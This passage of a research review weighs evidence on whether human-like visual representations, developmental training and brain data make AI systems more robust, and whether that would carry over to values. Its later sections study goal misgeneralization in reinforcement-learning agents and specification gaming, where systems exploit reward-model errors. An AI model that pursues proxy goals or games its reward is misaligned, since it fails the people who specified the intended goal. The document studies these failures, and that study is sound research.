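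$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where *N* counts the answers that follow each cue. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The training images may explain the difference, because ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn whole shapes. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer revealed the class. The same patch network retrained on these images scored only 10.0%.

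A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. Although it had not trained on any distortions, it also withstood noise, low contrast and most others better than the ordinary network did, with the exception of blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, but a version trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones reached 76.7%. The study's title says that increasing shape bias improves robustness, and for several years many researchers treated shape bias as a goal in itself.

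### Errors on the same images

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong should be

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

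Error consistency compares this with the observed share:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they share 10 of their 20 errors, both are right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, so their agreement is 0.80 and *κ* is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. *κ* would be 1 if they shared all 20 errors and −0.25 if they shared none.

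On the cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331, while ResNet-50 averaged 0.068 with people, barely above the 0 expected from unrelated errors. If each observer were right on 80 of 100 images, two people would share about nine errors, and a person and ResNet-50 would share about five, compared with four by chance.

Individuals vary widely around the human average. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measured every pair in a panel of ten people and found values from 0.150 to 0.812, with a mean of 0.489.

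High accuracy also limits how high *κ* can be. If people are right on 72% of images and a network on 95%, *κ* cannot exceed about 0.24, even if people also miss every image the network misses. A perfect network always scores zero because it has no errors to share. A low score can therefore mean either that a network recognizes objects differently from people or that it recognizes them more accurately.

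### Larger datasets closed much of the gap

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and pictures with added noise. The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. A transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million, beat them by a wide margin. Neither used a model of V1 or brain recordings. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, so they might have done better with more time.

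Error consistency improved much less. The more accurate networks made more human-like errors on five sets (sketches, outlines, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images) but not on the other 12. The mathematical limit may explain part of this, because those 12 were the sets on which networks had overtaken people.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation for human-like errors. Noisy Student had poor error consistency, while CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, came closest to people. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. Training a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP did not make it more robust, and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did very poorly on the unusual images. CLIP's advantage seems to depend on the combination of its objective and its transformer architecture.

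The ranking of individual networks is less certain than the gap between networks and people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the scores on this benchmark with confidence intervals. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the networks, but the intervals for different networks overlapped.

### Generative models and the effect of blur

By 2023 the most human-like model on this benchmark was Imagen, which generates images from text but can also classify them. Some researchers suggested that generative training was the reason. A generative model learns what images of a class look like, while an ordinary, discriminative classifier learns only what separates the classes. If this difference explained why Imagen's errors resemble human ones, it would support theories of the brain such as predictive coding.

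Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen first shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Without retraining the network, they did the same to the test images for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with no generative training, and also tried a simple blur.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual images |
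|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency with humans above Imagen's, and it halved the remaining gap between models and humans. Generative training is therefore not needed to explain Imagen's scores.

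Wolff and colleagues say the blur works because it imitates the eye and the first stages of visual processing, which pass on little fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. They chose the blur's strength using the benchmark itself, which could have inflated the result. But a filter based on 1979 measurements of human contrast sensitivity gave nearly the same error consistency, 0.365. Part of the original gap between networks and people therefore arose because the test gave networks detail that people couldn't use.

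*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares 11 ImageNet networks trained with different mixtures of generative and discriminative objectives. It finds that an intermediate mixture matches people best, which suggests that generative training has some role.

Recent vision models still make different errors from people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of image distortions for models trained on web-scale data, reports an error consistency between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that, for almost every model tested, one person's errors predict another person's better than they predict the model's.

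### Training on what a growing child sees

Newborns see blurry images with little contrast or color, and their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that followed the same progression. They used published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and matched each pass through the training images to one or more months of life. Early images were blurred and nearly gray. They always tested the networks on sharp, full-color images.

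The contrast step breaks an image into wave patterns and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here *t* is the simulated age in months, *P*max is the power of the image's strongest pattern, and *C* is contrast sensitivity, which rises from near 0 toward 1 in adulthood. The constant *β* sets how much a newborn misses, and *λ* controls how quickly the threshold falls. With *β* at 0.0001, a simulated newborn loses every pattern whose power is less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's.

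Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs. The ordinary version had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the developmental schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four points, and the strongest reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range.

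The contrast schedule contributed most to shape bias. In single training runs, it gave a shape bias of 0.73 on its own, and the blur schedule alone gave 0.41. All three parts together gave 0.85. But contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than sharpness, so the network spent longer on low-contrast images than on blurred ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the kind of degradation from the effect of its duration. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the ages at random, the network saw the same range of degraded images but developed a weaker shape bias, so the order also contributes.

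On images with severe noise, blur or bad weather, the network trained on the second of these schedules was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. On images whose quality was severely damaged, for example by compression, it was three to four times as accurate.

Lu and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 17% to 40% under FGSM attacks and from 11% to 39% under PGD attacks. But the largest ε was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step (1/255) if brightness runs from 0 to 1. VOneNet also did well against such tiny changes but failed at 4/255. The "black-box attacks" were random noise, which isn't designed to exploit a network's weaknesses. Lu and colleagues call their method a competitive alternative to adversarial training. That is reasonable for ordinary corruptions, where their method usually did better and took less than a quarter of the computing time, but the attacks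 were too weak to show that it is competitive for adversarial robustness.

A second test used scenes whose parts form a hidden shape, such as city buildings that outline a cat. The network with the strongest schedule named the hidden shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of three general-purpose AI models tested. The comparison with the general-purpose models is weak because their instructions, as published, were to choose one ImageNet label and did not mention a hidden shape, so a model that named the scene had followed them. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images named only 14.3% of the shapes despite its high shape bias, which suggests that the cue-conflict score does not measure shape recognition in general.

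*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports gains on corrupted images from a related schedule, in which networks learned without labels from videos of objects, and the videos' color and sharpness improved during training.

### Training on human similarity judgments

People's judgments are another possible training target, and they are much easier to collect than brain recordings. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a dataset in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They adjusted the internal representation of SigLIP, a large vision-language model, to predict these choices. This "teacher" then judged a large number of new image triplets from ImageNet, and other pretrained networks learned to give the same judgments. For each triplet, training minimized

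$$L=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p\,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability that a pair is the most similar of the three and *q* is the student's. Suppose a triplet shows a lizard, a fish and a fern. The teacher gives the two animals a probability of 0.8 and each other pair 0.1. A student that groups by color and texture might give 0.6 to the lizard and the fern, 0.3 to the two animals and 0.1 to the last pair. Its loss is about 0.61, and it falls to zero as the student adopts the teacher's probabilities.

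Ordinary networks did worst on comparisons across broad categories. One placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background. On these cross-category triplets, the networks chose the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of cases before this training and 66% to 69% afterward. A single person agreed with the majority of the others in 62% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the better networks did before this training.

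The training also raised every network's accuracy on photographs that most networks misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It improved accuracy when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as new breeds of dog. With one labeled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons.

This is better evidence of causation than the correlation Sucholutsky and Griffiths found across hundreds of networks, because here the same networks improved after the researchers changed their similarity structure. But the students also learned from SigLIP, a powerful model, and these comparisons are with the students before any such training. A fairer baseline would be students trained the same way by a SigLIP teacher without the human adjustment. Muttenthaler and colleagues also did not test resistance to adversarial attacks.

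### Doubts about shape bias

The cue-conflict images may not measure shape bias accurately. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out three problems. The "textures" often contain small shapes, and some were taken from pictures of many bottles side by side. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so the images contain more texture than shape. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have steered them toward shape.

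Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They either cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys shape but keeps texture, or smoothed away texture while keeping the edges. The table shows how accurate twenty people and three networks were on the altered images, as a share of their original accuracy.

| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 pieces | Shuffled, 6 × 6 pieces | Texture smoothed |
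|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when images were cut into small pieces and shuffled, though a network that recognized objects mainly by texture should cope well with this. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies on local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy it kept, without a change in architecture. But smoothing the images reduced the basic network's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2%, so the network depends on texture more than people do.

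The formula for shape bias also hides how well a network recognizes shapes or textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A network can therefore raise its shape bias just by getting worse at textures. Their new test uses separate images of clear shapes and clear textures, and scores how highly a network ranks the correct class among all its possible answers.

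Adversarial training significantly increased shape bias on the old test but had no significant effect on the new one, where it also did not make networks better at using either cue. Kim and colleagues had expected this and count it as evidence that their test works. That reasoning is somewhat circular, but the result does show that the apparent effect of adversarial training depends on the images.

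A higher shape bias also does not reliably make models more robust. In the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that models with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias but were less accurate on randomly degraded images. Blurring the test images raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 and lowered its accuracy on unusual images by six points. Burgert and colleagues cite two other studies. In one, training on repainted images may have improved robustness for reasons other than shape bias. In the other, neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted generalization.

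### Comparisons with matched data and training

A brain-inspired network's performance is evidence that biology adds something only if the network beats an ordinary one with the same data and training. Otherwise, it is easy to credit the wrong cause. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that SimCLR, a method for learning without labels, handled several distortions unusually well. Ordinary networks given the same altered training images did just as well, so the benefit came from the images rather than the learning method.

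Recurrent architecture alone has not produced human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared the recurrent CORnet-S with the feedforward ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict images, error consistency with people was 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.068 for ResNet-50, while the two networks' consistency with each other was 0.711. The much older AlexNet was slightly more consistent with people, at 0.080. As described earlier, CORnet-S's errors did become more human-like after training on IT recordings.

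The evidence for the developmental schedule comes from the most closely matched comparison. Lu and colleagues trained both versions of ResNet-50 on the same photographs, for the same number of passes and with the same standard image alterations, including some blur, so the gains on corrupted images must come from the schedule. The schedule imitates the quality of a child's visual input and leaves the network's wiring and learning rule unchanged. But it may not make errors more human-like. Lu and colleagues' main tests did not measure error consistency, and Wolff and colleagues report that earlier networks trained on blurred images scored well below 0.2 on that measure.

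It is also unclear whether the schedule would still help a network trained on hundreds of millions of images. Lu and colleagues used at most 1.5 million, and models such as CLIP already handle many distortions well after training on far more varied images. Training two CLIP-sized models on the same data, one with the schedule and one without, would show whether the schedule adds robustness at that scale.

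## Experiments on how learned goals and values generalize

The experiments described so far tested what networks recognize. Testing what a system pursues requires a system that acts, and researchers usually train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Several experiments with these agents separate their skills from their goals. A few other experiments give a learner human-like representations or brain data and then test its moral judgments.

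### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent's skill at avoiding enemies and crossing obstacles carried over to the new levels, but the goal of getting the coin did not, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

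The reward was correct throughout training, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other.

The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment and reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before. The result was slightly less stark in Langosco and colleagues' own comparison, where the agent missed the coin less often than an agent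 that could not see it would have.

Shah and colleagues' agent and Langosco and colleagues' agent both learned to run to the end, although only the first had a recurrent layer. That layer served as a memory and did not imitate the feedback connections of visual cortex, so the comparison is only weak evidence about brain-like architecture.

In another test by Langosco and colleagues, the agent used the same visual layers for its actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. It rated the spot just before the wall most highly, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the intended goal from the same visual features.

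### How much variety corrects the goal

A small change to the training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agent pursue it anywhere.

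Other tasks need more varied training before an agent learns the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

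*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of training mazes, and the best possible return in any maze is 1. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, the agent can be left with the wrong goal. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is compatible with the success of the 2% mixture in CoinRun.

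Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent does worst compared with an ideal agent:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)\Big]$$

Here *π* is the agent's way of choosing actions, *V* is its expected return, and *Λ* is the mix of mazes. The difference in brackets is called regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so searching for high regret produces more of those mazes. This has the same form as adversarial training, but it searches over situations rather than pixel changes.

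Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that nearly optimizes this objective must also do nearly as well as possible on the true goal in any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, methods that approximate the objective made goal misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it. The approach also requires that designers can generate the revealing situations and reward the agent correctly in them.

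### Which feature becomes the goal

When training leaves the goal ambiguous, the way a network encodes its input can determine which goal it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. A digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones. Most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the same gem. Those agents had probably learned to look for green, although their choice looks like a preference for shape.

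Agents trained by the same procedure could have different preferences just because their random seeds differed. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both reached its targets efficiently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A laboratory that trains a large model once could not tell whether that model was such an outlier.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their mazes, where shape usually mattered more than color. They trained 108 agents to reach one colored shape, or two in sequence, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. For 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never seen in training.

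Goals from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young describe this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object changes the feature weights *w* from their old values *w*₀ until the object reaches a fixed total value, 1/*τ*:

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The list *φ* marks which features the object has, and the table *S* sets how readily the network learns each one. Suppose the fixed total is 5, the learning strength is 2 for shapes and 1 for colors, and all weights start at zero. Shape then gets four fifths of each increase in value, and color gets one fifth. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. Further training on a red diamond adds only 4, because red already contributes 1, so "diamond" gets 3.2 and "red" rises to 1.8. The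 red cross is now worth 5.8 and the red diamond 5, so the agent would still favor its old goal.

The model predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one. A version without information about the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so order explains little of the variation. The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run per training sequence.

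These results suggest that visual representations play some role in how goals generalize. A network with a stronger shape bias might have gone to the red line instead of the yellow gem. That would be an improvement only if the designer wanted lines, and it would make the failure worse if the designer wanted yellow objects.

### Human-like similarity and human value judgments

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether a learner picks up human values faster and more safely if it groups actions as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, and a separate group rated how similar the actions were to each other.

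The learner first practiced on 25 of the actions. In each of 1,000 rounds it chose one of ten available actions and received a reward close to the average human rating. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further learning. A choice rated below 50 counted as bad. The learner's representation was a fixed table of similarities between actions, which it used to predict ratings *ŷ* for new actions from the ratings *y* it had seen:

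$$\hat y = K_{*}^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

*K* holds the similarities among the practiced actions, and *K*₍*₎ holds those between practiced and new ones. In a simplified version, the prediction for a new action is an average of the practiced actions' ratings, weighted by similarity. Suppose stealing a quarter is rated 10 and paying for coffee is rated 80, and the new action is cheating the taxi driver. A learner that weights the two ratings 0.9 and 0.1 predicts 17. A learner that judges similarity by the word "pay" might weight them 0.3 and 0.7 and predict 59, which would make the action look acceptable.

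The researchers first tested the idea in simulation. They calculated a similarity table from made-up morality scores, then corrupted it by replacing some of the scores with random ones. More corruption led to lower rewards and more immoral choices. This was almost inevitable, because the uncorrupted table already contained the answers.

The test with human ratings is more informative. It used similarity tables from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. The table below shows how strongly a model's similarity to people correlated with the learner's average reward.

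| Quality people rated | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Effect on social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Effect on popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

For eight of the ten qualities, the correlation was stronger on new actions than during practice. Wynn and colleagues had predicted that success on new actions would depend more on human-like similarities between practiced and new actions than on those among the practiced actions alone, and the results generally supported this. The benefit extended beyond moral values and was larger for social status than for honesty or fairness. For morality, the more human-like models made slightly more bad choices during practice.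 Wynn and colleagues attribute this to choices rated just below 50 and report that these models made far fewer severely bad choices.

A correlation of 0.13 across twenty models would not be statistically significant, so the reported significance presumably comes from counting repeated runs of each model separately. Wynn and colleagues got better evidence of cause and effect from another experiment, in which they gradually shifted each model's similarity table toward the human one and every model's performance improved.

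As a control, Wynn and colleagues used a similarity table based only on the length of each description. The learner made about 594 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds of practice with this table, compared with 38 with the human table. As expected, the human table was worse for learning to pick long descriptions. On new actions, however, it did slightly better than the length table at this task too, which they attribute to how they divided the actions.

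The effect was much weaker in nine large language models that chose actions directly from text. The correlation between human-like similarity and reward was 0.1. These models made almost no immoral choices, which left little room for improvement.

The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that human-like similarities help a learner extend correct human ratings to similar cases. People may have judged two unfair actions to be similar partly because both were unfair, in which case the table of human similarity judgments already contained some of the moral information. The new actions also came from the same set as the old ones. Unlike the CoinRun experiment, which moved the coin, this one had no test to distinguish learning the intended value from learning a convenient substitute.

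### Language models tuned on brain recordings

Brain recordings are another possible source of human-like representations. Mineault and colleagues list tuning AI on brain data among proposals that could help with both robustness and specification. Tuning language models on brain data resembles the neural regularization of vision networks, but researchers have mostly used it to study language.

Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, tuned the language model BERT to predict brain recordings. The tuned model predicted activity in language areas better than the original. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) applies a similar method to three speech models, using fMRI recordings of people listening to 27 stories. This tuning is meant to improve how the models represent meaning, not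 how they judge right and wrong.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, did use recordings made during moral judgment. Participants read short scenarios in an fMRI scanner and rated how moral each action was. Karpov and colleagues tuned four language models on these recordings, on ETHICS (a collection of everyday moral questions), or on both. The table shows average accuracy on the ETHICS test questions.

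| Model | Tuned on ETHICS only | Tuned on ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

The brain data did not consistently improve accuracy. Accuracy varied greatly between runs of the same model, and some averages come from only three or four runs, so both the small improvements and the large drop for DeBERTa are weak evidence of an effect.

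The tuning also failed to make the models more brain-like. For DeBERTa, the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity was 0.271 before tuning and 0.273 after tuning on both kinds of data. For BERT-large and RoBERTa, it fell slightly. The experiment can't show whether a closer match to the brain would improve moral judgment, because the tuning didn't produce one. Karpov and colleagues conclude that the field needs more recordings of moral reasoning.

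Even a success would have been limited evidence about values, because ETHICS tests whether a model can label actions as people do, and a model can do this without choosing its own actions by that standard.

### When the reward is wrong

In CoinRun the reward was always correct. Developers of language models often have no such reward, so they train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, *y*₊, to the other, *y*₋. A common version converts the scores *r* for a prompt *x* into a probability:

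$$P(y_{+}\text{ preferred to }y_{-})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_{+})-r(x,y_{-})\right)}}$$

Reward models also have robustness problems. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) altered answers in four ways that were unlike the training data, and reward models then ranked the better answer first less often. Its method, REFORM, uses the reward model to find answers that the model scores incorrectly and adds them to the training data. This reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it. On one dataset, REFORM increased the number of training examples from 42,537 to 46,790, while another method, RRM, used 340,296.

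*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tested reward models on reWordBench, which transforms the text a model has to score. Its method, CROME, was more accurate than both RRM and an ordinary reward model, usually by several times the variation between training runs. None of these methods draws on neuroscience. REFORM is closer to adversarial training, since both search for a network's mistakes and train on them.

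Training a system with a reward model can magnify the reward model's errors, because the system learns to produce whatever scores highly. If the true quality of answers and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal standard deviations, then on average half of a high-scoring answer's lead over a typical answer is error. If the errors' standard deviation is twice as large on unfamiliar answers, the share rises to four fifths for those answers. A system that searches widely for high scores will tend to find unfamiliar answers like these.

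Shah and colleagues distinguish this failure, specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong, from goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. A system trained with a reward model can have both problems. The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose depends on correct rewards in unfamiliar situations, so unreliable scores there weaken it.

### The missing test of learning rules

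No published study appears to have compared backpropagation with a more brain-like learning rule on a task such as CoinRun. The closest work covers only parts of the question. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and check whether they can reach them. It argues that better checks would reduce goal misgeneralization by rejecting bad targets. But this would not help in CoinRun if the agent checked only whether it could reach a target, because it can reach the end of the level.

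*A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain* (2018) presents Q-AGREL, a learning rule that combines a global reward signal with feedback from the chosen action. It nearly matched backpropagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but needed up to 2.5 times as many passes through the training data. These tasks reward the network for naming an image correctly, so they do not test which of several possible goals it has learned.

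Researchers could train CoinRun agents with both rules on the same levels, match their skill at reaching the end, and then move the coin. Because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied so much, they would need many training runs. They would also need to test the agents with an invisible coin as a baseline. Q-AGREL would probably make little difference, because it is mathematically equivalent to a form of backpropagation that updates only the value of the chosen action. A Hebbian rule would be more informative because it learns different features, but researchers would first have to use it to train agents that play the game well.

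## Arguments from robust perception to robust values

Few experiments test how values generalize, so the hope that human-like perception would give an AI system more reliable values rests mainly on argument. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People express their values in concepts such as harm, distress and consent.
2. A system that misclassifies unusual cases of a concept will misapply any value that depends on it.
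3. A system with human-like representations misclassifies fewer unusual cases, or fails in cases where people can foresee it.
4. Therefore, human-like representations make a system's values more reliable in new situations.

Mineault and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They warn that an AI system may misread human instructions in unfamiliar situations if it lacks "the primitives of the human mind", such as an understanding of causality, context and social norms. They also note that people already have experience with human-like intelligence, which is a reason to expect its failures to be easier to foresee. Mineault's shorter essay in The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, adds theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want. People use it to interpret ambiguous instructions, and Mineault hopes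 that studying how the brain does this will help AI systems do it too.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths make the related argument that a learner that groups actions as people do should extend human moral ratings to new actions more accurately. Other alignment researchers hope that shared concepts would make it easier to locate the human concept of "harm" in an AI system's model of the world, and then to train the system to avoid causing harm. Some suspect that the world divides into natural categories that any capable learner will discover. If so, AI systems could come to share human concepts without imitating the brain.

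The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the system will act on the value once it has recognized a case correctly. Mineault and colleagues don't assume that better perception would ensure this. Their roadmap lists reverse-engineering the sensory systems only as a way to improve robustness, and treats working out what the brain rewards during learning as a separate project aimed at specification.

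### Shared and disputed concepts

Training image recognition models on human similarity judgments improved their accuracy on difficult photographs, which gives some support to the claim that models with human-like representations misclassify less. But distress and consent are harder to recognize than dogs, because they depend on what happened earlier and what the people involved know.

Mineault and colleagues argue that human-like concepts might still help because people understand new situations by recombining familiar parts. Someone who has never seen a pink elephant can recognize one. Similarly, a system that represents injury, intention and permission separately could tell surgery from a stabbing, even if the operation was new to it. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and a system that has learned the features doesn't need an example of every combination. This is a good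 argument for concepts built from reusable parts, but a system might learn such concepts without resembling a brain in other ways.

Supervisors can guard against errors they foresee. A nurse who knows that a new colleague tends to overlook quiet patients can check on those patients. But if the nurse overlooks quiet patients too, neither will notice the mistake. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people favor their own family, political group and race, and that they can be manipulated. An AI system with the same tendencies might be easy to predict in general but still make the errors its human supervisors miss.

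For many values, people also don't agree on which answers count as errors. Almost everyone agrees on whether an ordinary photograph shows a dog. But if a patient with dementia nods when a doctor explains a procedure, two people can agree on everything the patient said and did and still disagree about whether the patient consented. Better perception can't settle their disagreement, because neither person has missed anything in the scene.

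Averaging people's judgments hides such disputes. If half of a group rates an action 20 out of 100 for morality and the other half rates it 80, the average is 50, the same as for an action that everyone considers neutral. A system trained only on averages would learn to treat the disputed action like the neutral one. This is a serious problem for a system that has to make fine moral distinctions. It matters less for preventing disasters, since people with very different values still agree that a robot should not kill its patients.

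### Recognizing is not caring

A system can recognize distress perfectly and do nothing to relieve it. Here, a system "cares" about distress if distress affects its choices even when no other goal depends on it. A salesperson who uses a customer's anxiety to close a sale recognizes the anxiety but doesn't care about it in this sense.

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) illustrates this distinction with a man named Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queuing will get him some, and that nobody minds. These are all facts about the world, and they give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already wants ice cream. Learning what Ahmed feels doesn't change this, because his feelings are also facts about the world. Hunters and soldiers, for example, use theory of mind to predict the animals and people they are about to kill.

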